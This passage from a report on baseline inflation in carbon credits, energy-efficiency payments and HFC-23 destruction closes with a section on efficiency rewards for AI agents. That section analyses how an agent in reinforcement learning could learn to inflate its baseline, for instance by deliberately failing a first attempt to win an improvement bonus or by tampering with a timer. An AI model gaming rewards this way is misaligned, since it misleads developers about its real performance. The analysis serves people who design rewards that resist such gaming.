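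In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a method under which developers no longer set their own baselines. Verra's contractors estimate future deforestation for a whole country or state, map where it is most likely, and assign each project its share. Because all the projects share one total, they cannot each claim the worst of the region's deforestation. Baselines last six years instead of ten.

The change has been slow to take effect. The maps for the first two Brazilian states were ready in June 2025, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025). *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, reports that by April 2026 final maps existed for Peru and five Brazilian states, and Verra was about to issue the first credits under the method. Calyx Global estimates that 15 established Brazilian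 projects would receive about 40 per cent fewer credits on average, though some would lose 90 per cent or more and a few would gain.

A 40 per cent cut in claimed savings would be a large improvement but might not be enough. Swinfield and colleagues found that the average project claimed 4.1 times its real savings. With the same cut, it would still claim about 2.5 times its real savings.

Some projects postponed switching to the new maps, because a project that requests verification within six months of its map's release may use its old baseline for one more round. Calyx Global expected two of five Peruvian projects seeking verification to keep their old baselines this way, and probably all four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia. This may be adverse selection, since projects with the most generous old baselines gain most from hurrying, but some developers may have been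 unable to wait.

The new baselines still depend on forecasts based on average deforestation over the previous ten years, so they will be too high wherever deforestation is falling. The maps can also overstate the risk to a well-guarded reserve, because they do not fully account for how people use the land. Developers still choose the figures for how much carbon their forests hold and measure deforestation in their own projects. Swinfield and colleagues propose instead to issue credits only after comparing each project with control sites over the same years.

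### Cookstoves

Cookstove projects give households stoves that burn less wood or charcoal, or use a cleaner fuel. A project's credits depend on how much fuel the household used before, how much it uses now, and the emissions from each unit of fuel. Few projects measure these directly for every household, so most developers rely on surveys, laboratory tests and standard values.

*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) recalculated the reductions from 51 projects in 25 countries, replacing the developers' weakest assumptions with findings from published research. The projects had received 26.7 million credits, 9.2 times their recalculated reductions of about 2.9 million tonnes. The table shows the effect of correcting each assumption alone. A figure below 1 means the assumption led to too few credits.

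| Assumption | Credits issued ÷ credits after correction |
|---|---|
| Share of the wood that does not grow back | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 1.5 |
| Share of new stoves in use | 1.4 |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 |
| Fuel use before and after | 1.4 |
| Continued use of the old stove | 1.1 |
| Extra cooking because the new stove is cheaper to run | 1.0 |
| Emissions from each unit of fuel | 0.6 |

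None of these errors is enormous, but they multiply. Three errors of 1.4 produce 2.7 times too many credits.

The largest source of excess credit concerns regrowth. If new trees replace those cut for firewood, they reabsorb the carbon, so a project should earn credits only for saving wood that would not have grown back. Developers' figures for the share of wood that does not grow back averaged three times the published estimates. Better estimates had been available for eight years, but every project in the sample used a higher figure.

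Surveys were another weak point. In one method, interviewers ask households whether they used the new stove in the past week or month. A "yes" counts as full use for one or two years, with a discount if the household also reports using the old stove. People often give the answer they think the interviewer wants. The projects reported that 86 per cent of stoves were in use and that these cooked 98 per cent of meals. In independent studies, the figures were 58 and 52 per cent. Some developers had records of fuel purchases but did not use them to calculate reductions.

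One error made baselines too low. Countries had agreed not to award CDM credits for reducing deforestation, so the CDM's stove methods assumed that households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. This assumption understated the emissions from the wood they burned.

The independent studies covered similar projects, not the same ones, and their results vary widely. Their estimates of the share of meals cooked on the new stove, for instance, ranged from 16 to 85 per cent. The total is therefore more reliable than the figures for particular methods, some of which have confidence intervals that start at zero. Projects that sold wood pellets and tracked fuel use through meters or sales records provide the clearest contrast, as they were over-credited only 1.5 times.

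Roth, Masera and colleagues replied for the Cleaner Cooking Coalition in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*. They welcomed the scrutiny but, judging by their title, disagreed about the remedy. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want carbon markets to fund only stoves that meet the World Health Organization's standard for clean cooking. Most of these stoves need gas, electricity, ethanol or pellets, which the poorest households may be unable to keep buying.

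### American Efficient

Some American grid operators hold capacity auctions, in which they pay power plants to commit to being available in the future. In 2009 PJM and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, began to let energy efficiency compete in these auctions. A company that reduced peak demand by a megawatt could earn the same payment as a power plant that committed to supply one.

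A meter can measure a power plant's output but not the energy saved by an efficient refrigerator, because the saving depends on what the shopper would have bought without the programme. The implied baseline is that the shopper would have bought a less efficient model.

American Efficient collected roughly half a billion dollars from PJM and MISO over more than a decade. It contracted with retailers and claimed the savings from efficient products that shoppers had bought. According to *What Regulators Can't See* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Foley Hoag, the company offered shoppers no rebates, did not study whether it had influenced their purchases, and had no way to check whether anyone had installed the products. It eventually accounted for more than 70 per cent of the energy efficiency in PJM's market.

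FERC found that American Efficient did not meet two requirements in the market rules. A company had to own the ability to reduce demand, or control it by contract, and its programme had to be "designed to achieve" reductions. On 15 April 2026 FERC imposed a penalty of $722 million, one of the largest in its history, and one commissioner called for a criminal investigation.

The best argument for American Efficient is that both grid operators accepted its claims year after year. Neither had a meaningful test of whether a programme caused the savings, and PJM stated on its form that it would rely solely on a company's sworn statement that it controlled the savings. But PJM had also told American Efficient that it had not reviewed the company's contracts and did not endorse its practices, so payment did not prove approval. The argument is stronger on causation than on control, because the operators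 barely tested causation but the company had to swear to control.

PJM and MISO both decided to stop paying for energy efficiency in their capacity auctions. FERC approved PJM's decision in 2024 and MISO's in 2025, before it penalised American Efficient. This ends the over-crediting, but it also ends payments to programmes that do persuade people to buy efficient products. Foley Hoag warns that the change will make it harder to meet rising demand from data centres.

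### What a rule on conduct would have caught

In the Maine cases, FERC expected customers to run their plants as usual while the operator set their baselines. A similar rule would have caught almost none of the errors described here, because the baselines would have been just as wrong even if forests had been managed as usual and households and shoppers had behaved normally. American Efficient broke rules about what it could claim to control, which did not require anyone to change their electricity use.

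A rule on conduct could matter more if forest baselines come to depend on current behaviour. West and colleagues warn that if regulators used control sites to set baselines, someone could deliberately damage those sites to make a project look better. Swinfield and colleagues see a similar risk with baselines for whole states or countries, because people who expect their region to join a scheme might clear more forest before it does.

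The first baselines under VM0048 were fairly safe from deliberate inflation. For the Brazilian state of Acre, Verra used deforestation from 2011 to 2020, a period that ended before it released the method. But Acre's baseline expires at the end of 2026. If Verra again uses the previous ten years, the next baseline will include about three years in which landowners and officials knew the rule. A single project would usually be too small to change the state's average much, but a state government could raise the average by relaxing enforcement.

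## Changes to the rules and what each one achieved

In 2010, after Carbon Market Watch showed how closely plants were running to their cut-offs, the CDM's Executive Board suspended AM0001 and asked its Methodologies Panel for stricter rules. The Board adopted version 6 of the method in November 2011 (*CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). By then China was taxing the credits heavily and the European Union had decided to ban them. The new method changed the baseline, B, in the payment formula p × (B − E), while the tax and the ban reduced the price, p, that plants could expect.

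### Older data and no new plants

Plants could not have inflated data from before anyone knew about the scheme, but AM0001 used data up to the end of 2004, more than a year after the CDM Executive Board first approved the method. The Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, a draft of version 6, kept the same years but changed the limit on a plant's creditable output from its highest year to its average over the three years.

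Suppose a plant made 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in the three baseline years. Its limit falls from 10,000 tonnes, the highest year's output, to 9,000 tonnes, the average. Producing an extra 900 tonnes in the last year to inflate the baseline would have raised the old limit by 900 tonnes but would raise the new one by only 300.

The draft also extended the ban on new plants to individual production lines, so that only lines started before 2002 could earn credits. This stopped companies from building lines for the credits, but it left a growing part of the industry with no reason to destroy its waste. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* reports that developing countries made about 558,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2009, of which 288,000 came from lines that could not earn credits. At a waste ratio of 3 per cent, the top of the plausible range, those lines could have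 released HFC-23 equivalent to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

### A benchmark that plants could not influence

Version 6 replaced the 3 per cent ceiling on the waste ratio with an external benchmark, which is a baseline taken from something the party being paid cannot influence. The panel had first offered the Board a choice between 1 and 1.4 per cent. CDM Watch (2011), now Carbon Market Watch, rejected both and asked for 0.2 per cent.

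The table applies each ceiling to the earlier example of a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at $1,700 a tonne, with CERs at $10. It leaves out the small cost of destroying the gas.

| | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERs per year | 3.51 million | 1.17 million | 234,000 |
| Revenue from CERs | $35.1 million | $11.7 million | $2.34 million |
| Revenue from one more tonne of HCFC-22 | $3,510 | $1,170 | $234 |
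| CER price that would cover the cost of that tonne | $4.84 | $14.53 | $72.65 |

Either of the lower ceilings removes the reward for extra waste, because almost no plant can run below 1 per cent. The Öko-Institut's 2014 study *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects*, by Lambert Schneider and Martin Cames, gives the lowest waste rates recorded at a CDM plant as 0.88 per cent over one month and 1.06 per cent over six months. Under the old rules, the example plant lost $17.6 million a year if it tuned its reactor to cut waste from 3 to 1.5 per cent. With a 1 per cent ceiling, it loses no credits and gains about $315,000 of refrigerant.

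The 0.2 per cent ceiling does more than the 1 per cent ceiling to discourage plants from making refrigerant just for the credits. CDM Watch warned that credits could exceed the cost of making HCFC-22 even at 1 per cent. That would have been true at the $16 some traded CERs fetched in 2011, but not at the roughly $7 that HFC-23 plants were getting. Carbon Market Watch calculated that at 0.2 per cent, credits would lower the cost of HCFC-22 by no more than a third, even if CERs rose to $30.

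Lowering the ceiling alone could have led plants to vent more HFC-23, because the old formula gave credits for gas destroyed, up to the ceiling, and deducted nothing for gas released. With a 1 per cent ceiling, the example plant could have burned 100 of its 300 tonnes, vented the other 200 and still earned every available credit. The draft of version 6 subtracts any HFC-23 that an eligible line forms but does not destroy. If the plant vents 50 tonnes, it earns credits for 50 tonnes instead of 100.

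The Board also considered letting plants use 1.2 per cent if they burned the waste from their ineligible lines too. The panel found that this could bring back the old problem. In its example, a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on eligible lines, so the higher ratio is worth 702,000 extra credits. To qualify, it must destroy at least as much HFC-23 from its ineligible line, which makes 2,000 tonnes at a ratio of 2 per cent and so forms only enough for 468,000. By raising the ratio on that line to 3 per cent, the plant would qualify. (The panel's note says 2.5 per cent, but its own figures require 3.)

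The draft deals with this by requiring ineligible lines to make at least a fifth of the site's HCFC-22. A line of that size produces enough waste to qualify at any ratio above 0.8 per cent, so its operator does not need to create more.

The draft still gives operators one incentive to keep waste high. If a line averages less than 1 per cent in any month, that average becomes its new ceiling. An operator able to run the example plant at 0.9 per cent would lose 117,000 credits a year by doing so for a month. This hardly matters for HFC-23, because few plants can get that low, but it would matter wherever participants can easily beat the benchmark.

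Version 6 came too late to show how plants would have run under it. It applied only when a project renewed its crediting period. At the same meeting, the Board renewed a project in Ulsan, South Korea, under the old rules, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). That renewal was worth up to 4.3 million credits for the period since January 2010. None of the 12 plants that Munnings and colleagues studied finished its first crediting period before June 2013, by which time European companies could no longer use the credits.

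### Baselines below business as usual

The 0.2 per cent proposal was intended partly to make plants destroy far more gas than they were paid for. No plant could run at that ratio without an incinerator, so it was not an estimate of business as usual. Carbon Market Watch argued that the unpaid reductions would make up for any remaining perverse incentives.

Munnings and colleagues use a framework from Bento and colleagues (2015) to weigh unpaid reductions against excess credits. Lowering a baseline increases unpaid reductions and cuts excess credits, provided that participants still join, which depends on how cheap the reductions are.

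At a waste ratio of 3 per cent and a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, a plant destroys 15 tonnes for every tonne that earns a credit. With running costs of $0.08 a tonne, each credit costs $1.20, so a plant that already has an incinerator would carry on at almost any likely credit price. The factory from the beginning of the report emits 100 tonnes in business as usual and can cut 20 of them at $4 each, with credits at $10. With a baseline of 90 tonnes, it receives $100, spends $80 and still takes part. With a baseline of 85, it would receive only $50, so it stays out and cuts nothing. A baseline 15 per cent below business as usual is therefore enough to keep the factory out, while the HFC-23 plant would take part even with a baseline 93 per cent below its actual waste.

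A regulator can instead discount the credits, for example by issuing one for every two tonnes. This makes up for some over-crediting but is a poor defence against inflation. In the earlier example, the factory could create an extra tonne in the baseline period for $3 and earn $10 from it. Halving the credits lowers the reward to $5, which is still more than the $3 cost. A discount large enough to push the reward below $3 would also stop the factory from making its genuine cuts, which cost $4 a tonne. Discounting can prevent inflation without losing real reductions only where creating waste costs more than cutting it.

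### China's tax on credit revenue

China's levy cut plants' income from carbon credits, as discounting the credits would have, but without the benefit to the climate. China Law & Practice's *Implementation of New Clean Development Mechanism Measures* (2006) explains that the government claimed ownership of the country's emission reductions as a natural resource. It took 65 per cent of the revenue from HFC credits, 30 per cent from nitrous oxide credits and 2 per cent from renewable energy, energy efficiency and several other types. Projects the government had approved before 12 October 2005 were exempt.

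The tax steered developers towards renewable energy but did little to discourage plants from producing extra waste. Creating and destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost the example plant about $3,000 and earned it $117,000 in credits, so the government would have had to take more than 97 per cent of the credit revenue to make extra waste unprofitable. At that rate, the plant would have needed over 20 years to pay for its incinerator, so it would probably never have bought one.

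The tax did not change the number of credits either. A European company could still emit a tonne for each credit it bought, whoever kept the money. The Environmental Investigation Agency put China's revenue from the CDM at almost $1.3 billion by late 2011, which it said was enough to pay for destroying all the country's HFC-23 for decades. But seven or eight Chinese plants outside the scheme were still venting the gas.

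### Bans on using the credits

European companies were the main buyers. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* reports that in 2009 they used 46 million HFC-23 credits, worth about €552 million, to cover their emissions. These made up 59 per cent of all the offsets they used.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned companies from using HFC-23 credits from 1 January 2013, along with credits for cutting nitrous oxide emissions from the production of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Companies could still use credits for earlier reductions to cover their 2012 emissions until the end of April 2013. The Commission argued that the profits from HFC-23 credits encouraged plants to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. European governments were meanwhile paying into a fund to help developing countries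 stop producing HCFC-22. The Commission also thought the plants had already earned enough to pay for destroying HFC-23 in future.

New Zealand acted faster because it expected to receive the credits that Europe no longer wanted. Its emissions trading scheme set no limit on international credits, and the Ministry for the Environment's *Proposal to Restrict the Surrender of HFC-23 and N2O Industrial Gas CERs* warned that these credits would "inevitably flood" in. Of the 52 responses to the ministry's consultation, 42 generally supported a ban. Opponents said a ban would raise costs and should wait for a UN decision.

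The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change (Unit Register) Amendment Regulations 2011* took effect on 23 December 2011, one day after the official notice. Companies could still use credits they already held in the national registry and, until June 2013, credits they had agreed to buy under earlier contracts. These exemptions protected businesses that had bought in good faith, and the short notice left little time to stockpile more credits.

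Europe's longer notice gave plants time to collect many more credits. They had received 288 million by May 2011, just before the EU adopted its ban, and 540 million by July 2015. Nearly half of all HFC-23 credits therefore came after regulators knew about the problem.

A ban on buying the credits removes every incentive to inflate baselines, because a higher baseline earns nothing if nobody buys the credits. But it also ends the payment for destroying HFC-23. The Öko-Institut found that by 2014 CER prices had fallen well below €1, as supply exceeded demand across the whole market. HFC-23 incinerators had no other source of revenue, unlike wind farms in the CDM, which could keep operating by selling electricity.

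### The threat to vent the gas

According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China threatened in 2011 to release all its HFC-23 unless the EU reversed its ban. The agency reported in June 2013 that plant operators in China and India were considering releasing the gas. By November, officials or operators in India had said that no plant there was doing so. By then, South Korea appeared to be taking steps to prevent releases, and Mexico had no plans to control the gas. Industry experts told the Öko-Institut in 2014 that the Chinese CDM plants were still destroying their HFC-23.

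The threat had force only because governments had not required plants to destroy the gas. Doing so cost a small fraction of what the credits had paid. New Zealand's environment ministry cites an estimate by Michael Wara and David Victor (2008) that governments and companies would spend about €4.7 billion on HFC-23 credits, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. For the example plant, an incinerator and ten years of running costs total about $16 million, while the credits bring in $351 million at $10 each.

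Paying those costs directly removes the reward for inflation, because a plant doesn't profit from creating more waste. Schneider and Cames recommended that countries regulate HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol, with money from its Multilateral Fund for plants that did not yet have incinerators. They acknowledged that credits had led plants to destroy HFC-23 very thoroughly. CDM plants usually released less than 0.01 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, while plants in industrialised countries released an average of 0.4 tonnes.

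China began subsidising HFC-23 incinerators at plants outside the CDM, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense. In the same year, countries agreed the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which has required its members since 2020 to destroy the HFC-23 their factories produce. EHN's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* notes that this duty applies only "to the extent practicable" and that enforcement is weak.

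### What the atmosphere shows

These policies reverse the incentive to misreport. Under the credit schemes, a plant gained by forming more HFC-23 and had to prove that it burned the gas. Once it is obliged to destroy the gas without earning credits, it gains by leaving its incinerator off and reporting that it was on. Scientists can check total emissions independently because HFC-23 stays in the air for more than two centuries and remote stations can measure how fast it accumulates.

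Stanley and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that the Chinese and Indian programmes should have cut world HFC-23 emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Emissions rose instead, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

HFC-23 emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024). The 2023 figure was still about five times what countries had reported, and equal to roughly 206 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that the study traced 40 per cent of the emissions to eastern China.

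The measurements are strong evidence that countries' reports are wrong, but they do not show which plants are responsible. Some operators may be venting gas they claim to destroy, or making HCFC-22 that they do not report. Other industrial sources probably explain only a small part of the gap between the measurements and the reports, although estimates of those sources are very uncertain.

Credits did not necessarily work better than the obligations. Emissions were already large while the CDM was paying, because so many plants were outside it, and their 19 per cent fall since 2019 suggests that the obligations may have had some effect. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets for reducing HFCs. Those targets cover the production and use of HFCs as products, so meeting them is weak evidence about emissions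 of a waste gas.

### Baselines that participants report themselves

Electricity companies can check reports much more easily, because every customer has a meter. Deepan Muthirayan, Pramod Khargonekar and colleagues proposed a demand-response scheme that uses this advantage. Each customer reports its own baseline in advance. When the operator needs to reduce demand, it picks some customers at random and pays them to use less. The others must use the amount they reported or pay a penalty.

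Suppose the rebate is $1 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.20, and the penalty is larger than that. A customer exaggerates its baseline by one kilowatt-hour. If the operator picks it, it earns an extra $1. If not, it has to waste a kilowatt-hour to match its report, which costs $0.20. Writing q for the chance of being picked, exaggeration pays if

q × $1 > (1 − q) × $0.20

With a 10 per cent chance, the customer expects to gain 10 cents and lose 18, so it does better to report honestly. With a 25 per cent chance, it expects to gain 25 cents and lose 15. The break-even point is one in six, the same as the share of event days at which wasting electricity began to pay under ordinary baselines. An operator can choose q, whereas the weather largely determines how often events occur.

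To keep q at 10 per cent, however, the operator must recruit about ten times as many customers as it needs for each event. Customers whose use is hard to predict may have to pay penalties even if they are honest. Some exaggeration remains, because a little extra air conditioning is worth nearly what it costs, and a customer with an efficient battery can match a false report for about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that cost, exaggeration is profitable unless q is below 2 per cent. The evidence for the scheme comes from theory and simulations, so how real customers would respond is unknown.

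The CDM in effect created such an exclusion by accident when the two HFC-23 plants reached their yearly limits early, and both then reported lower waste ratios. But regulators could not have routinely set baselines from such periods. Once operators knew that an unpaid month would determine their future credits, they would have had a reason to keep their waste high in that month too.

### The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism

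The successor to the CDM operates under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. Its rules, which countries agreed in Glasgow in 2021, require baselines to be below business as usual. Developers can base them on the best available technology that is affordable and environmentally sound, on the average emissions of the best-performing comparable activities, or on actual or historical emissions adjusted downwards. In May 2025 the mechanism's Supervisory Body adopted a more detailed standard that also requires baselines to become stricter over time.

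The technology and best-performer options are external benchmarks, so a single participant can do little to raise them unless it has very few competitors. The historical option still leaves room for inflation. If the factory in the earlier example raises its emissions from 100 to 130 tonnes in the baseline period and the regulator then takes off 10 per cent, the baseline is 117 tonnes instead of 90. Each extra tonne emitted still earns the factory $9 and costs it $3. The adjustment reduces over-crediting, but preventing inflation also requires a baseline period whose emissions the factory cannot influence.

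Under the Paris Agreement, almost every country now has an emissions target, and a country that authorises the sale of credits towards another country's target must add the same number of tonnes to its own emissions account. This gives governments a reason to refuse inflated claims. Russia's experience under Joint Implementation suggests that the safeguard will work only where the selling country's target is strict enough for the added tonnes to matter.

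Credits for destroying industrial gases may return under the new mechanism. In January 2026 a developer submitted *Recovery and plasma-based destruction of residual HFCs remaining in ISO tank containers* (UNFCCC, 2026), a method for destroying refrigerant left in shipping tanks after delivery. Anyone earning these credits could profit by leaving more refrigerant in the tank, but only if the credits were worth more than the refrigerant, which, unlike HFC-23, can be sold. A fixed allowance for each tank, based on what crews normally leave behind, would remove that incentive.

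## Where the baseline comes from in efficiency rewards for AI agents

An efficiency bonus for an AI agent uses the same formula as a carbon credit, p × (B − E). Here E is the number of seconds, dollars or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the agent uses on a task. The developer chooses the source of the baseline, B, which could be an older model's usage, the agent's other attempts at the same task, or the agent's own past usage.

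The paper mills in Maine inflated their baselines because people had worked out that it would pay. An agent in training does not have to work anything out. If wasteful actions earn a high score in one attempt at a task, which researchers call an episode, reinforcement learning makes those actions more likely. For training to teach baseline inflation, three conditions must hold:

- The agent's actions can raise the baseline.
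- The training program credits the resulting reward to those actions.
- The extra reward is greater than what the actions cost the agent.

Companies meet the condition about credit automatically, because money that arrives in August adds to their profit even if it came from a decision managers made in July. A training program counts only the rewards its designer assigns to an action, so it can leave out a later gain. Most of the differences between the designs below come from this.

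Machine-learning researchers also use the word "baseline" for an average score that they subtract from each attempt's score to make training less noisy. That average is not B, which is an amount of spending.

### A price on every token

The simplest design is a level price, with no baseline to inflate. If A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer of L tokens receives

reward = A − c × L

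Every extra token lowers the reward by c, but one value of c rarely suits all tasks. If the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a problem that takes 12,000 tokens to solve incurs a penalty of 1.2. This is more than the reward for solving it, so the agent does better to give up.

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, make tokens cheaper on hard questions. Their training program samples K answers to each question and finds the share that are correct, s. It then charges

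reward = A − β × L × max(s, 1/K)

The method penalizes each token most heavily on questions that the model always answers correctly. It halved a small model's token use without a significant loss of accuracy, and the trained model used more than five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones.

The agent's performance now affects the penalty per token, so in principle it could lower the penalty by failing. Suppose it answers a question correctly eight times out of eight. If it got one answer wrong, the penalty per token would fall by an eighth, but that answer would lose its reward of 1, and most of the saving would go to the other seven answers. Failing would therefore be worthwhile only if an answer's total token penalty were at least eight times the reward for being right.

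Another way to account for time is to maximise the reward an agent earns per hour, as in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026). In the classical theory behind this method, each hour in effect reduces the agent's reward by the best hourly rate it could achieve. If the developer estimates that rate from a slow agent, the deduction will be too small and the agent will have less reason to hurry, but it still gains nothing by being slow.

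### A fixed reference

A developer can also measure savings against something that stays the same throughout training. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, use a frozen copy of the model. Before training, they sample several answers to each question from the copy and record their average length, L_ref, and average accuracy, A_ref. The reward is

reward = L_ref / L − 1 + λ × (A − A_ref)

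where λ sets the importance of accuracy. If the copy used 1,000 tokens on average, an answer of 500 tokens earns a length reward of 1 and an answer of 2,000 tokens earns −0.5. The model in training cannot change L_ref, so waste only lowers its reward. With this reward, a model with 32 billion parameters cut its answers from 1,717 to 1,121 tokens on average, and its accuracy rose slightly.

In Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), *Kevin*, the reference is a program. Their model writes code for graphics chips, and a correct program scores

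score = 0.3 + reference program's running time / new program's running time

The model has several turns to improve its code. The training program credits each turn with its own score, plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the one after, and so on. Earlier turns therefore get credit for later success, which might seem to reward a slow start.

A model does not gain by writing slow code first just to improve on it later, because the score measures how fast each program is relative to a reference program, not how much it has improved. Suppose the model can write a program that runs 1.5 times as fast as the reference, which scores 1.8. If it does so on both of two turns, the first turn earns its own score plus 0.4 times the second turn's, or 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 2.52. If its first program instead runs at half the reference speed, the first turn earns only 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.52. A slow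 start increases the first turn's reward only if it leads to much faster code later, which the developer would also want. This assumes that the model cannot slow down the reference program or tamper with the timer.

Several reward designs from 2026 use a budget as the baseline. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared eleven reward formulas for agents. They drew each budget at random, independently of the task, and told the agent at every step how much remained. In one formula, which the developers of the model Kimi K3 also use, the agent receives −1 whenever it overspends, even if it completes the task. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a reward for search agents that increases with the unspent share of the budget.

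An agent cannot raise a budget that the developer draws at random. But outside training, people often set budgets from past spending. If an agent's budget for next month depends on its use this month, it can inflate its baseline by using more this month, even if its reward formula is the same.

Two of the formulas that Lamb and colleagues tested do respond to the agent's conduct, but in the opposite direction from an inflated baseline. They penalize the agent for exceeding a given budget, and the penalty grows the more often it does so.

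Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) point out in *HAPO* that once a model consistently beats a fixed reference, the reward can level off and stop encouraging further savings. A developer might then freeze the improved model and use it as the reference for another round of training. Long answers in one round would then raise the baseline in the next, just as the factory's emissions in year 1 raised its baseline in year 2. Ordinary training would still not teach the model to exploit this, because the first round ends before the second round's rewards exist.

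### The average of other answers to the same question

Many developers compare each answer with others that the same model gives to the same question. This adjusts automatically for difficulty, because a hard question makes all the answers longer. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, sample eight answers and give each correct one

reward = 1 − α × σ((L − mean) / spread)

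The mean and spread (standard deviation) are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, which earns 0.

The agent can raise this baseline by writing a long answer, but it learns nothing from doing so. In a simpler version, all the answers are correct and each receives 1 − a × (L − mean). If one of eight answers grows by 800 tokens, the mean rises by 100. The longer answer's length relative to the mean increases by 700 tokens, so it loses 700a, while the other seven answers each gain 100a.

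Training then compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, a difference known as its advantage. The long answer has lost 700a while the others have gained 100a, so its advantage falls by 800a. This is exactly what it would lose if the developer charged a level price of a for every token. In general,

advantage = −a × (own length − average length of the other answers)

The mean has cancelled out. The S-shaped curve makes the arithmetic less tidy, but lengthening a correct answer still never raises its own reward.

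If all eight answers doubled in length, the mean and spread would double too, and every reward would stay the same, so the agent is not penalized for being long-winded overall. Answers become shorter because each one earns more reward by being shorter than the rest. Huang and colleagues object that this comparison can reward a long answer merely because the others are longer. This can slow progress, but an answer still cannot increase its reward by adding unnecessary length.

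The pressure towards short answers can be too strong when a training method divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards. If all the answers to a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels α, the weight on the length penalty. Arora and Zanette calculate that when the rewards are evenly spread, the shortest answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, however small the developer makes α. When they trained with the division, accuracy dropped sharply along with length. Without it, and with α at 0.1, one of their models used 30 per cent fewer tokens on a set of mathematics problems and lost only 1 per cent in accuracy.

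Newer designs vary the comparison. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) describes a penalty based on how an answer's length and amount of reflection compare with the averages for correct answers. *HMPO* (2026), whose name refers to a median length, rewards only correct answers shorter than an adaptive budget. A median is harder to move than a mean because lengthening an answer that is already above the median doesn't change it.

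*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) includes in its comparisons another method, which scores each answer's length on a scale from the shortest to the longest answer in its group. The longest answer always gets the worst length score, so growing longer doesn't lower that score. But it stretches the scale, which raises the scores of the answers in between and leaves the longest answer further behind them.

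### The agent's own first attempt

A developer who wants an agent to correct its mistakes might pay it for improving between two attempts. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the weight on improvement. The total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + a × (r₂ − r₁) = (1 − a) × r₁ + (1 + a) × r₂

If a is greater than 1, a correct first attempt lowers the total.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total if a = 0.5 | Total if a = 10 |
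|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | −9 |

The first of the agent's two attempts acts as the baseline period. With a weight of 10, an agent that could answer correctly both times earns 2 points by doing so. If it gets the first attempt wrong on purpose, it loses only the one point it would have earned there, and it needs only a 2 in 11 chance of answering the second correctly to do as well on average.

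*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training taught models to give their best answer first and then barely change it. Its method, SCoRe, used an improvement bonus with a weight of 10, meant to make real corrections more rewarding.

SCoRe avoids rewarding bad first attempts by crediting each attempt only with its own reward and adding the bonus only to the second. The first attempt therefore earns just r₁, so the agent gains by getting it right. Since r₁ is fixed before the second attempt, the agent can then earn the bonus only by getting the second answer right. In effect, the bonus makes the second answer matter eleven times as much.

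The results give no sign that the model learned to fail first:

| Share of answers correct | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe with the bonus | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Programming, SCoRe with the bonus | 52.4% | 64.6% |

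The mathematics results are more informative because they include a version without the bonus. First attempts were equally accurate in both versions. In programming, first attempts became slightly worse, but the drop was only about two of the test's 164 problems. An earlier stage of SCoRe also trains the model to keep its first attempts close to those of the original model, which may have helped to keep them accurate.

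Kumar and colleagues also tried letting later rewards count towards the first attempt, at 80 per cent of their value. In that test they used a weight of 1, not 10, and the model went back to hardly correcting itself. This is not evidence about inflation, because with those settings the first attempt receives credit for

r₁ + 0.8 × (r₂ + r₂ − r₁) = 0.2 × r₁ + 1.6 × r₂

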